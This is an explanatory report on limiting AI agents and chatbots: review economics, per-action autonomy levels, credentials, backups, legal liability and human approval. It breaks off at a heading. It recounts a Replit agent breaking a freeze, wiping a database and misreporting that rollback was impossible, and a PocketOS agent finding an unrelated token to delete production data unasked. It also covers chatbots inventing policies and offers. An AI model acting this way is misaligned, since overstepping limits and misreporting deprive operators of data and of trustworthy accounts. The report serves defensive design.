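Tasks with more steps are more likely to fail. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and nothing corrects the failures, a 4-step task succeeds about 96% of the time and a 50-step task about 61%. For this reason, Zheng and colleagues typically keep each component of their data-repair system to three or four steps of reasoning.

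IMDA's tables leave out how easily people can notice an error, although this was one of the main differences between ExxonMobil's two systems. Engineers can check a repaired data set against the original source, but they have no equivalent source for checking a judgment about a well. When a system issues refunds, complaints would reveal mostly errors in the company's favour, because customers who receive too little will complain, while those who receive too much mostly won't.

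IMDA also lists autonomy among the factors that make failure more likely. Including it works for assessing an existing agent, but someone choosing a level of autonomy should score the other factors first, since they would otherwise need to know the level in order to choose it.

Dayos combined the factors by asking three questions about each type of IT ticket: how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent closes tickets without an engineer when a mistake would be minor and fully reversible, and a reviewer audits a sample of these tickets biweekly. For another 30% of tickets, such as failed connections between systems, the agent diagnoses the fault and an engineer must approve the fix. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes and updates to production systems.

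The method is easy to copy, but it depends on judging reversibility correctly. Dayos counts password resets and access requests as fully reversible. The company can revoke access, but if the agent gave it to an impostor, revoking it won't recover the files the impostor copied. A biweekly audit could also come too late to prevent the copying.

### A refund agent in numbers

Suppose an agent handles 10,000 refund requests a month and gets 2% wrong, and each uncaught error costs the company $60 on average. A person can review a request for $1.50 and catches half the errors. The largest 5% of refunds account for 60% of the losses. The company could let the agent work alone, review every request, or review only the largest refunds.

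| Monthly cost | Review | Uncaught errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | $0 | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Review everything | $15,000 | $6,000 | $21,000 |
| Review the largest 5% | $750 | $8,400 | $9,150 |

Reviewing every request is the most expensive choice. A review costs $1.50, but the average request carries an expected loss of $1.20 (2% of $60), so even a reviewer who caught every error would cost more than he or she saved. Reviewing the 500 largest refunds does save money, because their expected losses total $7,200, or $14.40 each. Catching half of those errors saves $7.20 for every $1.50 spent.

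*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same reasoning more generally, setting the right level of autonomy for each class of task at the point where expected harm and the cost of review balance. The calculation here makes reviewing everything look better than it is, because it assumes that reviewers stay equally alert through 10,000 requests. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models reviewers who tire and finds that sending them more decisions can make the outcome less safe.

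In practice the company wouldn't know the error rate in advance. Reviewing everything for the first month would cost $9,000 more than reviewing nothing and would give an initial estimate. But if reviewers missed about half of the 200 errors, the company might conclude that the agent errs only 1% of the time.

Now suppose the agent's payment tool also has a function for product recalls that refunds everyone who ever bought an item. One in 100,000 uses of the tool triggers this function by mistake and pays out $5 million that the company can't get back. If every request can trigger it, the expected cost is 10,000 ÷ 100,000 × $5 million, or $500,000 a month, which is more than 40 times the cost of all the ordinary errors. If a person reviewed every request and caught half of these mistakes too, the expected cost would still be $250,000 a month.

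The average also poorly describes what the company would experience. In about 90% of months there would be no mass refund, so a one-month trial would probably look fine. Over a year, the chance of at least one is about 70%.

The company also could not measure the rate in time to act on it. After three months without an accident, the true rate could still be as high as one in 10,000, ten times the assumed rate. The company should take the recall function away from the agent and leave it to an employee. It doesn't need to know the rate to do this, and it loses very little because recalls are rare and a person can handle them. The comparison between the three review policies is then useful again.

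### Setting levels for actions

The refund agent also shows the main weakness of autonomy levels, which is that one level has to cover everything an agent does. This agent reads order histories, writes to customers, and pays refunds of both $20 and $2,000. A level strict enough for the largest refunds would make it ask permission to look up an order, while a level that let it look up orders freely would also let it pay out any amount. Hsu and colleagues contrast this with self-driving cars, where a single scale works better because a car only carries passengers from one place to another.

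The usual reply is to assign a level of autonomy to each action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends matching human intervention to the risk, reversibility and complexity of each action. Safin and Balta's account of checkpoints fits this well, since a fixed pause for approval lowers the agent's autonomy only at that step. An agent can also be allowed to take part in an action but not to finish it on its own. At level A2 of the scale in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), for example, an agent can go ahead with a consequential action only after a person or an equivalent outside check has confirmed it.

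The World Economic Forum has a practical format for this, an authorization record that covers one agent system in one workflow. A company that uses the same agent for refunds and purchasing would need two records. Each record sorts actions into permitted, conditional and prohibited. For each consequential action, it lists why the action matters, whether anyone can reverse it, who must approve it and where to send problems. In the refund record, looking up orders and paying small refunds would be permitted, paying the largest 5% of refunds would be conditional, and mass refunds would be prohibited.

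This answers most of the objection, but judging each action separately misses harm that comes from a combination of actions, such as reading personal data and then emailing it out. A fraudster who knows that refunds over $200 go to a reviewer can ask for ten refunds of $190. The company therefore also needs limits on the agent as a whole, such as a maximum total per customer or per day.

Someone also has to be able to list the agent's actions. This is easy for an agent with six tools, but an agent that operates a computer through its screen has no such list, because a click can do anything the page allows. Unless the company can block the dangerous pages, it has to choose one level of autonomy for the whole agent, low enough for the worst action the agent could take.

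Large numbers of agents create a similar problem. The bank BNY reports that 20,000 of its employees are building agents on a shared platform, and it would be hard to assess every action of every agent by hand. Hsu and colleagues recommend that such a platform enforce a ceiling in software that prevents any agent built on it from exceeding a set level of autonomy or using a forbidden class of action. Teams can then choose lower levels for particular actions, and the ceiling limits the damage if an employee chooses badly.

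## Limiting what an agent can change

A coding agent deleted one company's live database in July 2025, and a different agent deleted another company's in April 2026. Both agents had been given written instructions meant to prevent this, but the software they worked with allowed the deletions.

### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for people in the software business. He spent nine days having Replit's agent build an application for it, describing what he wanted in ordinary language. SaaStr later published its own account, and the events went roughly like this:

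1. Replit gave the application a single database, which held the live records and which the agent also used for development. Lemkin's team had assumed that the two were separate.
2. Lemkin declared a freeze. A text file of instructions for the agent said "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission", and the team gave eleven warnings in capital letters.
3. The agent ran some database queries that came back empty. It then ran what Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database* describes as a database push command, which wiped the records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies.

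When Lemkin questioned the agent, it called the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part" and said it had panicked. It also said it had destroyed months of work, although the team had been building for nine days. It wrongly told Lemkin that Replit's rollback function could not restore the database. He tried the rollback anyway and got the data back.

The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already described rollbacks as covering database changes. SaaStr calls the agent's answer about rollback a lie, but also mentions that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, which is enough to explain a wrong answer. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that he would now challenge such a claim. Hackaday reported that no rollback existed and that everything was lost.

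Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that a deletion like this "should never be possible". Within 72 hours he announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from production ones, improve its rollback system and add a mode in which the agent could only plan and chat. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze.

### PocketOS, April 2026

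PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. It was using Cursor's coding agent, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and kept its data with the hosting company Railway. Its founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, describes what happened on Friday 24 April:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a credential that didn't match.
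2. It set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the unit of storage in which Railway keeps a database. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It looked for an API token, a digital key that lets one program give orders to another, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it worked for every operation, including deletion.
4. It sent Railway a single delete command. The volume held the production database, and Railway deleted it without asking for confirmation, along with the backups on the same volume. This took nine seconds.

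On Saturday morning, rental firms had no record of the people who arrived to collect cars. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct newer bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Reports often say the outage lasted 30 hours, which is roughly the time between the deletion and Crane's post. By then PocketOS was running again with large gaps in its data. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane announced on Sunday, about two days after the deletion, that the missing data had been recovered. The restoration took 30 minutes once Crane had reached Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper. Railway told Chandler (2026, *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*) that much of the delay arose because a support engineer thought somebody was already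 working on the request.

Cooper blamed a "rogue customer AI" that had a token with full permissions, but Railway also changed its own software. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reported that the data had been recovered, apparently in full, and that neither Cursor nor Anthropic had made a statement.

### Why a written rule is weaker than a permission

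| Case | Limits that existed only as instructions | Limits that software could have enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | Make no changes without permission; show every proposed change first | A separate production database; read-only access to live data; a cap on how many records a command can remove |
| PocketOS | Never guess; never run destructive git commands unless the user asks | A token that could only manage domains; confirmation by a person; delayed deletion; backups stored away from the data |

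A model receives an instruction as text, along with the task, the code and any error messages, and chooses its next action based on all of them. A clear instruction makes a forbidden action less likely, perhaps much less likely, but doesn't prevent it, because nothing checks the action against the instruction before the agent takes it.

Permissions limit what an agent can change because a separate program enforces them. When the agent sends a command, the database or hosting service checks what the agent's access token allows and rejects anything else, regardless of how the agent understood its task or how good its reasons were.

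Instructions also need interpretation. The rule that the PocketOS agent quoted afterwards prohibited destructive "git commands". Git tracks versions of code, and the agent deleted the volume through Railway, so it arguably did not break the letter of that rule. A careful engineer would have seen that the same reasoning applied. A token that could only manage domains would not have allowed any kind of deletion, including kinds that nobody had thought to forbid, however the agent interpreted the rule.

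The agent also listed the rules it had broken, in what the press called a confession, but this is weak evidence of why it acted. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* notes that such systems generate text from patterns in their training data and the current conversation. ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue* argues that a fluent explanation written afterwards may have nothing to do with what caused the action, and that the session log is a better record. ServiceNow sells software for controlling agents, but following this advice doesn't require buying any.

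Written rules are still useful because they take little effort to write and can cover matters that permissions can't, such as asking the user when a request is ambiguous. Enforced limits can also fail. According to Crane, in December 2025 Cursor acknowledged a bug in its Plan Mode, which is meant to prevent an agent from making changes. A user had typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands. A limit in the database or the hosting service is therefore safer than one that exists only in the tool that runs the agent.

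### Separate identities and narrow credentials

Least privilege for an agent starts with giving it its own account. An agent that uses an employee's account can do whatever the employee can, as Kiro apparently could at Amazon, and the logs may not show whether the agent or the employee took a given action. In ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*, Aaron Rose of the security company Check Point recommends that every agent have its own account, minimal permissions and a real-time record of its actions.

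A narrower token would have stopped the PocketOS agent at the fourth step, when it sent the delete command. Crane says that Railway offered no way to restrict a token by operation, environment or resource. Railway disputes this in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, where Abdelwahab writes that the company already had tokens for a single project or environment, but concedes that its software didn't make the choice obvious.

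Both may be partly right. A token that worked only in the test environment could not have affected production. But PocketOS wanted a token for managing domains, and the project tokens Abdelwahab describes are limited in where they work, not in what they can do there. If the domains belonged to the production environment, a project token for managing them could presumably still have deleted the production volume.

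Short-lived credentials also help, because a token that expired after an hour would probably have been useless by the time the agent found it. Railway now encourages users to connect agents through a service that issues short-lived tokens after a person logs in and leaves none on the user's disk.

The drawback is that someone has to set up these accounts and renew the credentials, and work stops whenever an agent needs access that nobody foresaw. Narrower credentials will also fail more often, and an agent may respond by looking for others, as the PocketOS agent did when it went looking for a token after a credential failed. A company that introduces narrower credentials should also remove any stronger ones from the files its agents can read. The Daily WTF, a site about bad software, criticised PocketOS for keeping the token in its code.

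### Separating test from production

If test and live data had been in separate databases, the command in the Replit incident would have wiped only test records. The reconstruction by Wang, Alam and colleagues supports this, since its agents destroyed live records only when an ordinary test could reach them.

PocketOS had a separate test environment, and the agent was working in it. The separation failed because a token in the project's files worked both inside and outside that environment. The agent later wrote that it had guessed that deleting a test volume would affect only the test environment. An effective separation has to cover credentials and storage as well as environment names.

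According to Replit's current documentation, its agent can't modify the production database. The agent can change the structure of the development database, for example by adding a column, and the change reaches production when the user publishes the application. Before that, Replit flags anything that could remove data, lets the user test the application on a copy and waits for approval. This separation has drawbacks, since publishing can take the application offline briefly and users have to correct live data by hand.

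Publishing still carries some risk. If the agent has renamed a column and the user doesn't confirm the rename when Replit asks, Replit drops the column's data, so the protection depends on how carefully the user reads the approval prompt.

### Reading before writing

An agent can usually diagnose a problem without permission to change anything. Replit's agent now examines live data through a read-only copy. If it had had only that access in 2025, it could still have reported that its queries had come back empty, and a person could have investigated. The copy may be slightly out of date, though, and a repair the agent could make in seconds has to wait for a person.

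Read-only access would have helped PocketOS less, because the agent found the token by reading a file. An agent that can read a folder and send commands over the internet effectively has every permission that the keys in that folder grant.

Software makers can also remove a dangerous command. Prisma, which makes a database management tool, dropped the reset command from version 8 (Madden, 2026, *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*). This helps when an agent misuses a standard tool, but it would not have stopped the PocketOS agent, which sent its command directly to Railway. Removing the command also means developers lose a convenient way to wipe a test database.

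### Caps on amount and rate

A rate limit on destructive operations, which Crane complains Railway lacked, would not have saved the data, because the agent needed only one command. A useful cap has to limit how much an agent can destroy, however many commands it uses. A rule that blocked any command removing more than 100 records would have stopped Replit's agent, which removed about 2,400. The rule would also have to cover commands that remove a whole table at once, since these don't delete records one by one. For storage volumes, a sensible cap would prevent a coding agent from deleting any.

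Caps are more useful for refunds, purchases and emails, where each action is small and the harm comes from repetition. But they also block legitimate bulk work. The mail-order company's clean-up agent proposes 2,000 deletions a day and would soon reach a daily cap of 100. The company would need a different cap for each agent and someone to adjust it when the work changes.

### Delayed and reversible deletion

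When a person deleted a volume on Railway's website, the company waited 48 hours before destroying the data, and the person could cancel in that time. This delay would have made the PocketOS deletion easy to undo, but the agent used an older interface for programs, where deletion was immediate. Railway has since extended the delay to that interface. Abdelwahab describes the general aim as making destructive actions slow and recoverable ones fast.

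A delay barely slows the agent, because it can carry on with its work. The company does pay for storage it no longer wants, and personal data that a customer has asked it to erase stays a little longer. The delay also has to be long enough for someone to notice the deletion. Crane noticed within minutes, but a 48-hour delay that starts on Friday afternoon ends on Sunday afternoon, so a database used only on weekdays could be gone before anyone returned to work. Replit allows seven days to recover a production database that a user has removed.

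The agent must not have permission to shorten the delay, and users need to know that they can reverse the deletion. Lemkin's data was recoverable, but the agent's false answer nearly stopped him from trying to restore it. Vanlightly, an engineer, argues from this case and a similar one involving Google's Gemini that agents are bad at recovering from their mistakes, and that their builders therefore have to plan for recovery from the start.

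### Backups beyond the agent's reach

A backup protects against an agent only if the agent's credentials can't delete it. The PocketOS backups were on the same volume as the database, so the last step of the incident deleted both. Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not customers set up their own. For more than 30 hours, Railway didn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data.

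After Claude Code destroyed his course website, Alexey Grigorev made more backups in more places and began testing daily that he could restore them. He also turned on deletion protection in his infrastructure software and at Amazon. Chandler points out that none of these measures changed the agent itself.

Backups hardly slow an agent down, but storing them costs money and testing them takes time. They also lack any data recorded after the last copy. That can be up to a day of bookings with a nightly backup, and it was three months of data with PocketOS's old backup.

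### Are these just ordinary security failures?

Almost every limit described here is older than AI agents. The Identity Defined Security Alliance argues that the PocketOS story is about how a company grants, restricts and recovers from privileged access, not about what used the credential. A badly written script could have sent the same command. The remedies support this view, since Railway's delay works no matter who requests the deletion. So does the Replit case, where the agent faced no technical obstacle because it already had access to the live data.

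PocketOS is a harder case. Information Age reports that when critics said the company had given the agent too much access, Crane replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it." Most employees with a credential problem in a test environment would have asked a colleague. The agent instead searched unrelated files for another key and used it to delete storage without checking what was there.

The people who describe working around restrictions as typical of agents often have something to sell. Abdelwahab says that agents work faster than people, take more steps and tend to keep going after a mistake. Zavery, an executive at ServiceNow, told Fortune (2026) that AI software "can be very, very aggressive and very fast". Anthropic, which has less reason to advertise the problem, reported in October 2026 that in most of the unintended actions it found, its own model had worked around a restriction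 instead of stopping. None of these sources measures how often agents do this or compares them with employees who meet the same obstacle.

The difference seems real, but it affects how urgent the limits are more than which limits to use. A powerful token in a forgotten file might do no harm for years if only employees could find it, because they have little reason to look and would worry about the consequences of using it. Once an agent works in those files every day, the company should assume the agent will find the token and may use it. When a deletion takes nine seconds, a person watching has almost no chance to stop it.

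Security engineers plan for intruders who will try every way in, but many companies are less strict about what their own staff can access. An agent has an employee's access but lacks an employee's reasons to be careful, so companies need to guard against it as strictly as they would against an intruder. Programs that scan code for access keys left in it by mistake have existed for years, and running one before giving an agent access to the files takes little effort.

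## Limiting what a system can tell and promise customers

Permissions and backups do little to make a chatbot safer if it can only send text. Its mistakes cause harm when a customer acts on them, and the company may then have to pay.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

On 11 November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver. The airline offers reduced fares after a death in the immediate family. According to the website's chatbot, a customer who had "already travelled" could still claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. Moffatt bought full-price tickets both ways and applied for a refund of the difference within a week. Air Canada refused because its policy, on a page linked in the chatbot's answer, excludes requests made after the trip.

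These facts come from the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision in British Columbia. The airline made three arguments:

- It was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. News reports often state that Air Canada called the chatbot a separate legal entity, but this was how the tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, summed up the argument. He called it "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was simply part of the airline's website.
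- Moffatt could have found the correct rule on another page. Rivers replied that customers had no reason to trust that page more than the chatbot, or to check one part of a website against another.
- The terms of its contract with passengers protected it. Air Canada never produced those terms, so this defence failed for lack of evidence. A company that did produce its terms might do better.

Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, which came to C$812.02 with interest and fees.

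Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about its chatbot, so nobody has established what kind it was. A scripted bot with an out-of-date sentence could have given the same answer, though PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) calls the refund policy "fabricated". Correcting the sentence would fix a scripted bot, but it wouldn't stop a language model from inventing a policy.

### What courts and regulators have held since

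The closest later case is from Germany, where the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled in May 2026 against Aesthetify, a beauty clinic run by two doctors. Someone had asked the clinic's chatbot whether the doctors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, and it answered yes. Neither has completed any specialist training, and the chatbot's next answers gave them two more titles that don't exist. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer association that sued, has published the judgment.

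The clinic argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, that it had learned only from the clinic's own accurate texts, and that users know AI makes mistakes. The court held that none of this would excuse the clinic. After the association complained, the clinic had quickly added an instruction to answer neutrally and a filter that blocked the German word for a medical specialist. The court took this as proof that the clinic controlled what its chatbot told people. Patients were also bound to ask about qualifications, so the clinic could have made the same changes before launch. In response to the argument that users know AI makes mistakes, the judges said the clinic was unlikely to have installed a chatbot if its customers didn't believe the answers. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the ruling was not yet final in June, and the clinic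 may appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

The Regional Court of Munich took a similar view of Google's AI search summaries. Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* describes a temporary injunction that bars Google from spreading false claims about two publishers. *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) reports that the court rejected Google's argument that users could check the summaries for themselves.

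In January 2026, a Chinese court ruled in favour of the provider of a general-purpose AI app that had given a user the wrong address for a university campus. When the user objected, the app promised ¥100,000 if it was wrong and suggested suing at the Hangzhou Internet Court, which the user did. According to City News Service, the court reasoned that AI has no legal capacity and so cannot make a binding offer. Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, explains that Chinese courts consider whether the provider was at fault, and that clear warnings and technical safeguards count in the provider's favour.

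The rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest. The Chinese app was answering a question about an unrelated university, while Moffatt had asked an airline about its own fares. The Canadian and German decisions also concern misleading information, and neither holds that a chatbot can make a contract. A company whose chatbot misdescribes the company's own terms is therefore in a weak legal position, but it is less clear whether a chatbot can commit the company to a new deal.

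DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) found no comparable US decision as of June. A California law, AB 316, prevents defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) says in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that a business is responsible for an AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company supplied the agent. RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) notes that the guidance isn't binding, although the consumer law it explains is.

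### How a chatbot invents a policy

According to eWeek, when customers asked about unexpected logouts in April 2025, Cursor's support bot invented a single-device policy and called it "a core security feature". Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy* reports that the company's co-founder, Michael Truell, blamed the logouts partly on a bug in how the software managed user sessions. The company's support documents therefore probably didn't explain the problem customers were asking about.

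A language model generates its reply a small piece at a time, based on what is likely to follow the question and any other text it has received. TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries* explains that the model learns these probabilities from a vast number of texts and that nothing in this process checks the result against the facts. Companies often explain unexpected logouts by citing a security rule, so the model's reply is likely to cite one too, whether or not this company has such a rule.

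Many companies add a search step, called retrieval, in which a program looks for relevant passages in the company's documents and gives them to the model along with the question. If the search finds nothing useful, the model still produces a plausible answer unless something stops it. An instruction to admit when it doesn't know will help, but the model can break that instruction, as coding agents broke their written rules.

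A model can also give a wrong answer even when it has the correct source text. New York City launched a chatbot in 2023 to explain its rules to business owners, and The City (2024) reported that it was meant to draw on more than 2,000 official web pages. Wilkins's *Fight City Hall* describes an answer in which the chatbot cited city information but wrongly concluded that an employer could take part of a worker's tips. The chatbot also advised that shops could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids.

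### Why a correct page elsewhere doesn't help

The correct information was easy to find in each of these cases. Air Canada's chatbot linked to it, and the clinic's website had accurate profiles of both doctors. Quartz reported that when New York's chatbot answered that landlords could turn away tenants on rental assistance, the city's own website had the correct rule, that they could not.

But people use a chatbot to avoid searching through pages, and they have no reason to open a link when the answer looks complete. Moffatt learned of the contradiction only after the flights. In New York, a landlord could read the chatbot's answer and then reject a tenant who might never have seen the chatbot. The correct page is more useful to the company, which can check the chatbot's answers against it before launch.

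### Answering only from approved text

A company can restrict a chatbot to approved text in two ways. In the looser version, the model receives approved passages and writes an answer in its own words. New York's chatbot was meant to work this way, and the clinic says its chatbot was too, but both gave false answers. In the stricter version, the model only chooses which passage to show, and the customer sees that passage word for word. The model can still choose the wrong passage, but it can't invent a policy.

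The stricter version sounds stiff and can't combine two rules to answer an unusual question. Someone also has to write and maintain the text for every common question. It is probably worth it for refunds, cancellations and legal rights, but a chatbot that helps people choose a coat can use its own words.

### Refusing when there is no source

A chatbot that rewords approved text needs a way to decline a question when its search finds nothing relevant. Usually a program scores how well the passages match the question and blocks the answer if the score is below a minimum. The company has to choose that threshold, and a stricter one also blocks more questions that the chatbot could have answered.

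Suppose customers ask 1,000 questions and the approved text doesn't answer 100 of them. Each refusal costs $4 because an employee has to answer instead. The last two columns show the total cost if each invented answer costs the company $5, as one about opening hours might, or $60, as one about refunds might.

| Threshold | Invented answers | Refusals | Total at $5 each | Total at $60 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
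| Lenient | 40 | 80 | $520 | $2,720 |
| Strict | 5 | 295 | $1,205 | $1,480 |

The lenient threshold is cheaper for opening hours and the strict one for refunds, so a company should set them separately by topic.

Refusals can work badly, as they did with New York City's chatbot. After the first reports of unlawful advice, the city added disclaimers and appeared to limit which questions the chatbot would answer, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) says the city's own review found that the chatbot had failed to answer 23 of 48 questions it should have answered. When the auditors asked how a business should dispose of its trash, the chatbot replied that it had no information, but it gave a detailed answer when they repeated the question. Typing "nyc"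 instead of "NYC" could also change the result.

The agency running the chatbot said that it was over 95% accurate and that about 2.25% of responses drew negative feedback. The auditors calculated an accuracy of 85% to 93% for August 2025, based on the number of questions asked. They also found that 50 of the 70 users who rated an answer in July and August gave a negative rating. Those 50 ratings equal about 2% of the more than 2,200 questions asked, so the agency's figure reflects users' satisfaction only if everyone who left no rating was satisfied. Mayor Zohran Mamdani called the chatbot "functionally unusable", and the city had taken it down by 4 February 2026.

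### Forbidding commitments

In June 2026 a Toronto car dealership's chatbot, "Quinn", offered Zach Giacomelli C$27,162.79 for his used BMW. A salesperson then told him the dealership would pay C$20,000 at most. *BMW Dealer Forced to Pay $5,000 Extra for Used X3* (Edelstein, 2026) reports that, after an employee's miscommunication, the chatbot mistook the amount Giacomelli owed on the car for the price the dealership would pay. Despite that headline, no court was involved, and Giacomelli had not accepted the offer. The dealership honoured it after CBC News called. Autoblog's *BMW Dealer Pays Up After AI Chatbot Makes Costly X3 Offer* (2026) reports that only employees can now make such offers.

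The dealership's new rule is the simplest limit on commitments. The chatbot can collect the car's details and book a visit, but a person quotes the price. Customers wait somewhat longer for a price as a result, and the company loses sales if they go elsewhere in the meantime.

Blocking particular words is cruder. The clinic's filter stopped the false claims about its two directors, but it presumably also blocked true answers about other doctors who had worked there and really were specialists. A filter can also miss commitments that use ordinary words. Quinn's message to Giacomelli included "let's lock it in today at 3:30", which a lawyer told CBC News could reasonably suggest an agreement.

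The CMA expects businesses to answer accurately about prices and customers' rights, and not to make those rights hard to use, so forbidding a chatbot to discuss refunds and prices is not a solution. The chatbot should be able to explain the refund policy but not grant exceptions to it.

### Capping what the chatbot may grant

A cap on claim amounts lets a chatbot settle small claims by itself. In *When your agent promises something that is not true*, Vonk (2026) warns that the cap is a compromise between harm and convenience but starts to look like policy once it is in a settings file.

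A cap in the payment system doesn't stop a chatbot from promising more than it can pay out. If the cap is $50, the chatbot can still write that $200 is on its way. To prevent this, the refund system can decide the amount and insert it into a fixed message, so that the model never writes the figure.

The cap must also come from a source other than the information the chatbot might misread. A cap based on the Toronto dealership's valuation records would have blocked the offer, but one based on the same note the chatbot misunderstood would have let it through.

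### Offering a person on request

In August 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Taco Bell was reconsidering where to use its voice-ordering system, which it had installed at more than 500 drive-throughs. Customers had complained about mistakes and delays, and some had played tricks on the system. In one widely shared video a customer ordered 18,000 cups of water, and an employee then seemed to take over. A limit on quantities would catch an order like that, but some people place absurd orders because they can't find another way to reach a person, and a customer in a line of cars can't easily go and look for one.

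Always offering customers a person to talk to makes such tricks unnecessary. The drawback is the cost of staff, and a company that has already cut its support team may have to rebuild it, as Klarna and Commonwealth Bank found.

Even then, the employee needs to know what the chatbot told the customer. Moffatt phoned an Air Canada representative on the day of the first booking and learned the approximate discounted fare. The evidence does not show that the representative mentioned the rule against claiming the discount later, perhaps because nobody had asked. An employee who could see the chat transcript could have noticed the error.

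### Telling customers that they are talking to a machine

Giacomelli didn't know that Quinn was a chatbot, and some of Cursor's customers thought "Sam" was a person. Since 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Act has required businesses to make clear that a customer is dealing with an AI system. According to Vonk, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of global turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies.

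Disclosure takes almost no effort, and it gives customers a reason to ask for a person or get an important promise confirmed, but it doesn't make the answers more accurate. New York's disclaimer told business owners not to treat the chatbot's responses as legal advice, even though the chatbot's main purpose was to explain the city's rules.

Vonk expects companies to argue that customers who are told they are using a chatbot are partly responsible for checking its answers. The German courts rejected similar arguments, while Chinese courts count warnings somewhat in the provider's favour. A company should therefore tell customers they are using a chatbot, but should not rely on that notice as a defence.

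### One question, with and without the limits

Suppose a man writes to the mail-order company to ask whether he can return a $180 coat. His father ordered it and died before it arrived, and the son has opened the parcel. The company's approved text allows refunds on unopened items within 30 days and doesn't mention deaths or opened parcels.

Without limits, the model writes a sympathetic reply and, because many shops make exceptions after a death, adds that bereaved families can return opened items within 90 days for a full refund. The son pays $12 to post the coat, the warehouse rejects it, and he has to argue for his refund using a screenshot of the chat, as Moffatt did.

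With the limits in place, the same question goes like this:

1. A notice tells the son that he is writing to an automated assistant and can ask for a person at any time.
2. The search finds the returns policy, and the model drafts the same sympathetic reply.
3. One program finds nothing in the policy about 90 days. Another finds a promised refund that the refund system has not approved. Either result is enough to block the draft.
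4. The son instead sees the returns rule word for word, with a note that only an employee can make an exception.
5. He asks for an employee, who receives the whole conversation.
6. The next morning the employee approves the $180, which is above the chatbot's $50 cap, and confirms it in writing.

The son waits overnight, and the company pays for a few minutes of an employee's time. The company has two checks at step 3 because either could fail, particularly one that uses another language model to compare the draft with the policy.

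### Wrong approved text, and customers who give up

These limits can't correct a mistake in the approved text. UK customers who buy online can usually cancel an order within 14 days of delivery, even if they have opened the parcel. If the mail-order company sells online in the UK, its returns rule would be wrong for those customers, and the chatbot would repeat it word for word to everyone who asked. An outdated policy causes the same problem, much as an outdated wiki misled the engineer at Amazon. Somebody has to be responsible for each approved text and review it whenever the policy or the law changes.

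The limits also don't help a customer who gives up before reaching a person. If the son had read at step 4 that only unopened items qualify and closed the page, he would have left no complaint and would have counted as satisfied under the New York agency's method. The company can count the conversations that end right after a refusal or while the customer is waiting for an employee, but it can't tell from that count how many of those customers were owed a refund.

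## Placing human approval where it works

Many limits on autonomy depend on a person saying yes or no. A clerk approves the deletions, a second engineer signs off a change to a live system, and an employee decides whether the son can return the coat. Human approval prevents harm only if the person recognises a bad request, and the evidence suggests that people often don't.

### Why reviewers miss errors

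Automation bias and approval fatigue often occur together, but they have different causes. Automation bias comes from trust, as when a clerk who has seen an agent make a hundred correct deletions expects the next one to be correct too and checks it less. Approval fatigue comes from the volume of requests, so it affects even a clerk who distrusts the agent if there are 2,000 to review. Sending the clerk fewer requests should reduce fatigue but may do little about misplaced trust.

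*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explained why reliable machines are hard to supervise. In process plants and aircraft, engineers had automated a job because a machine did it better than people, and then asked a person to check that the machine was doing it properly. Experiments had shown that even a highly motivated person can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. An operator will therefore monitor a machine badly once it has worked well for a long time. Plants often made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are, and clicking "approve" takes even less thought.

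An approver has an advantage over those operators because the agent stops and presents each request. But Bainbridge's other points still apply. When a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, the person can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. People who no longer do a job also lose the skill needed to judge it.

### Doctors' signatures at Cigna

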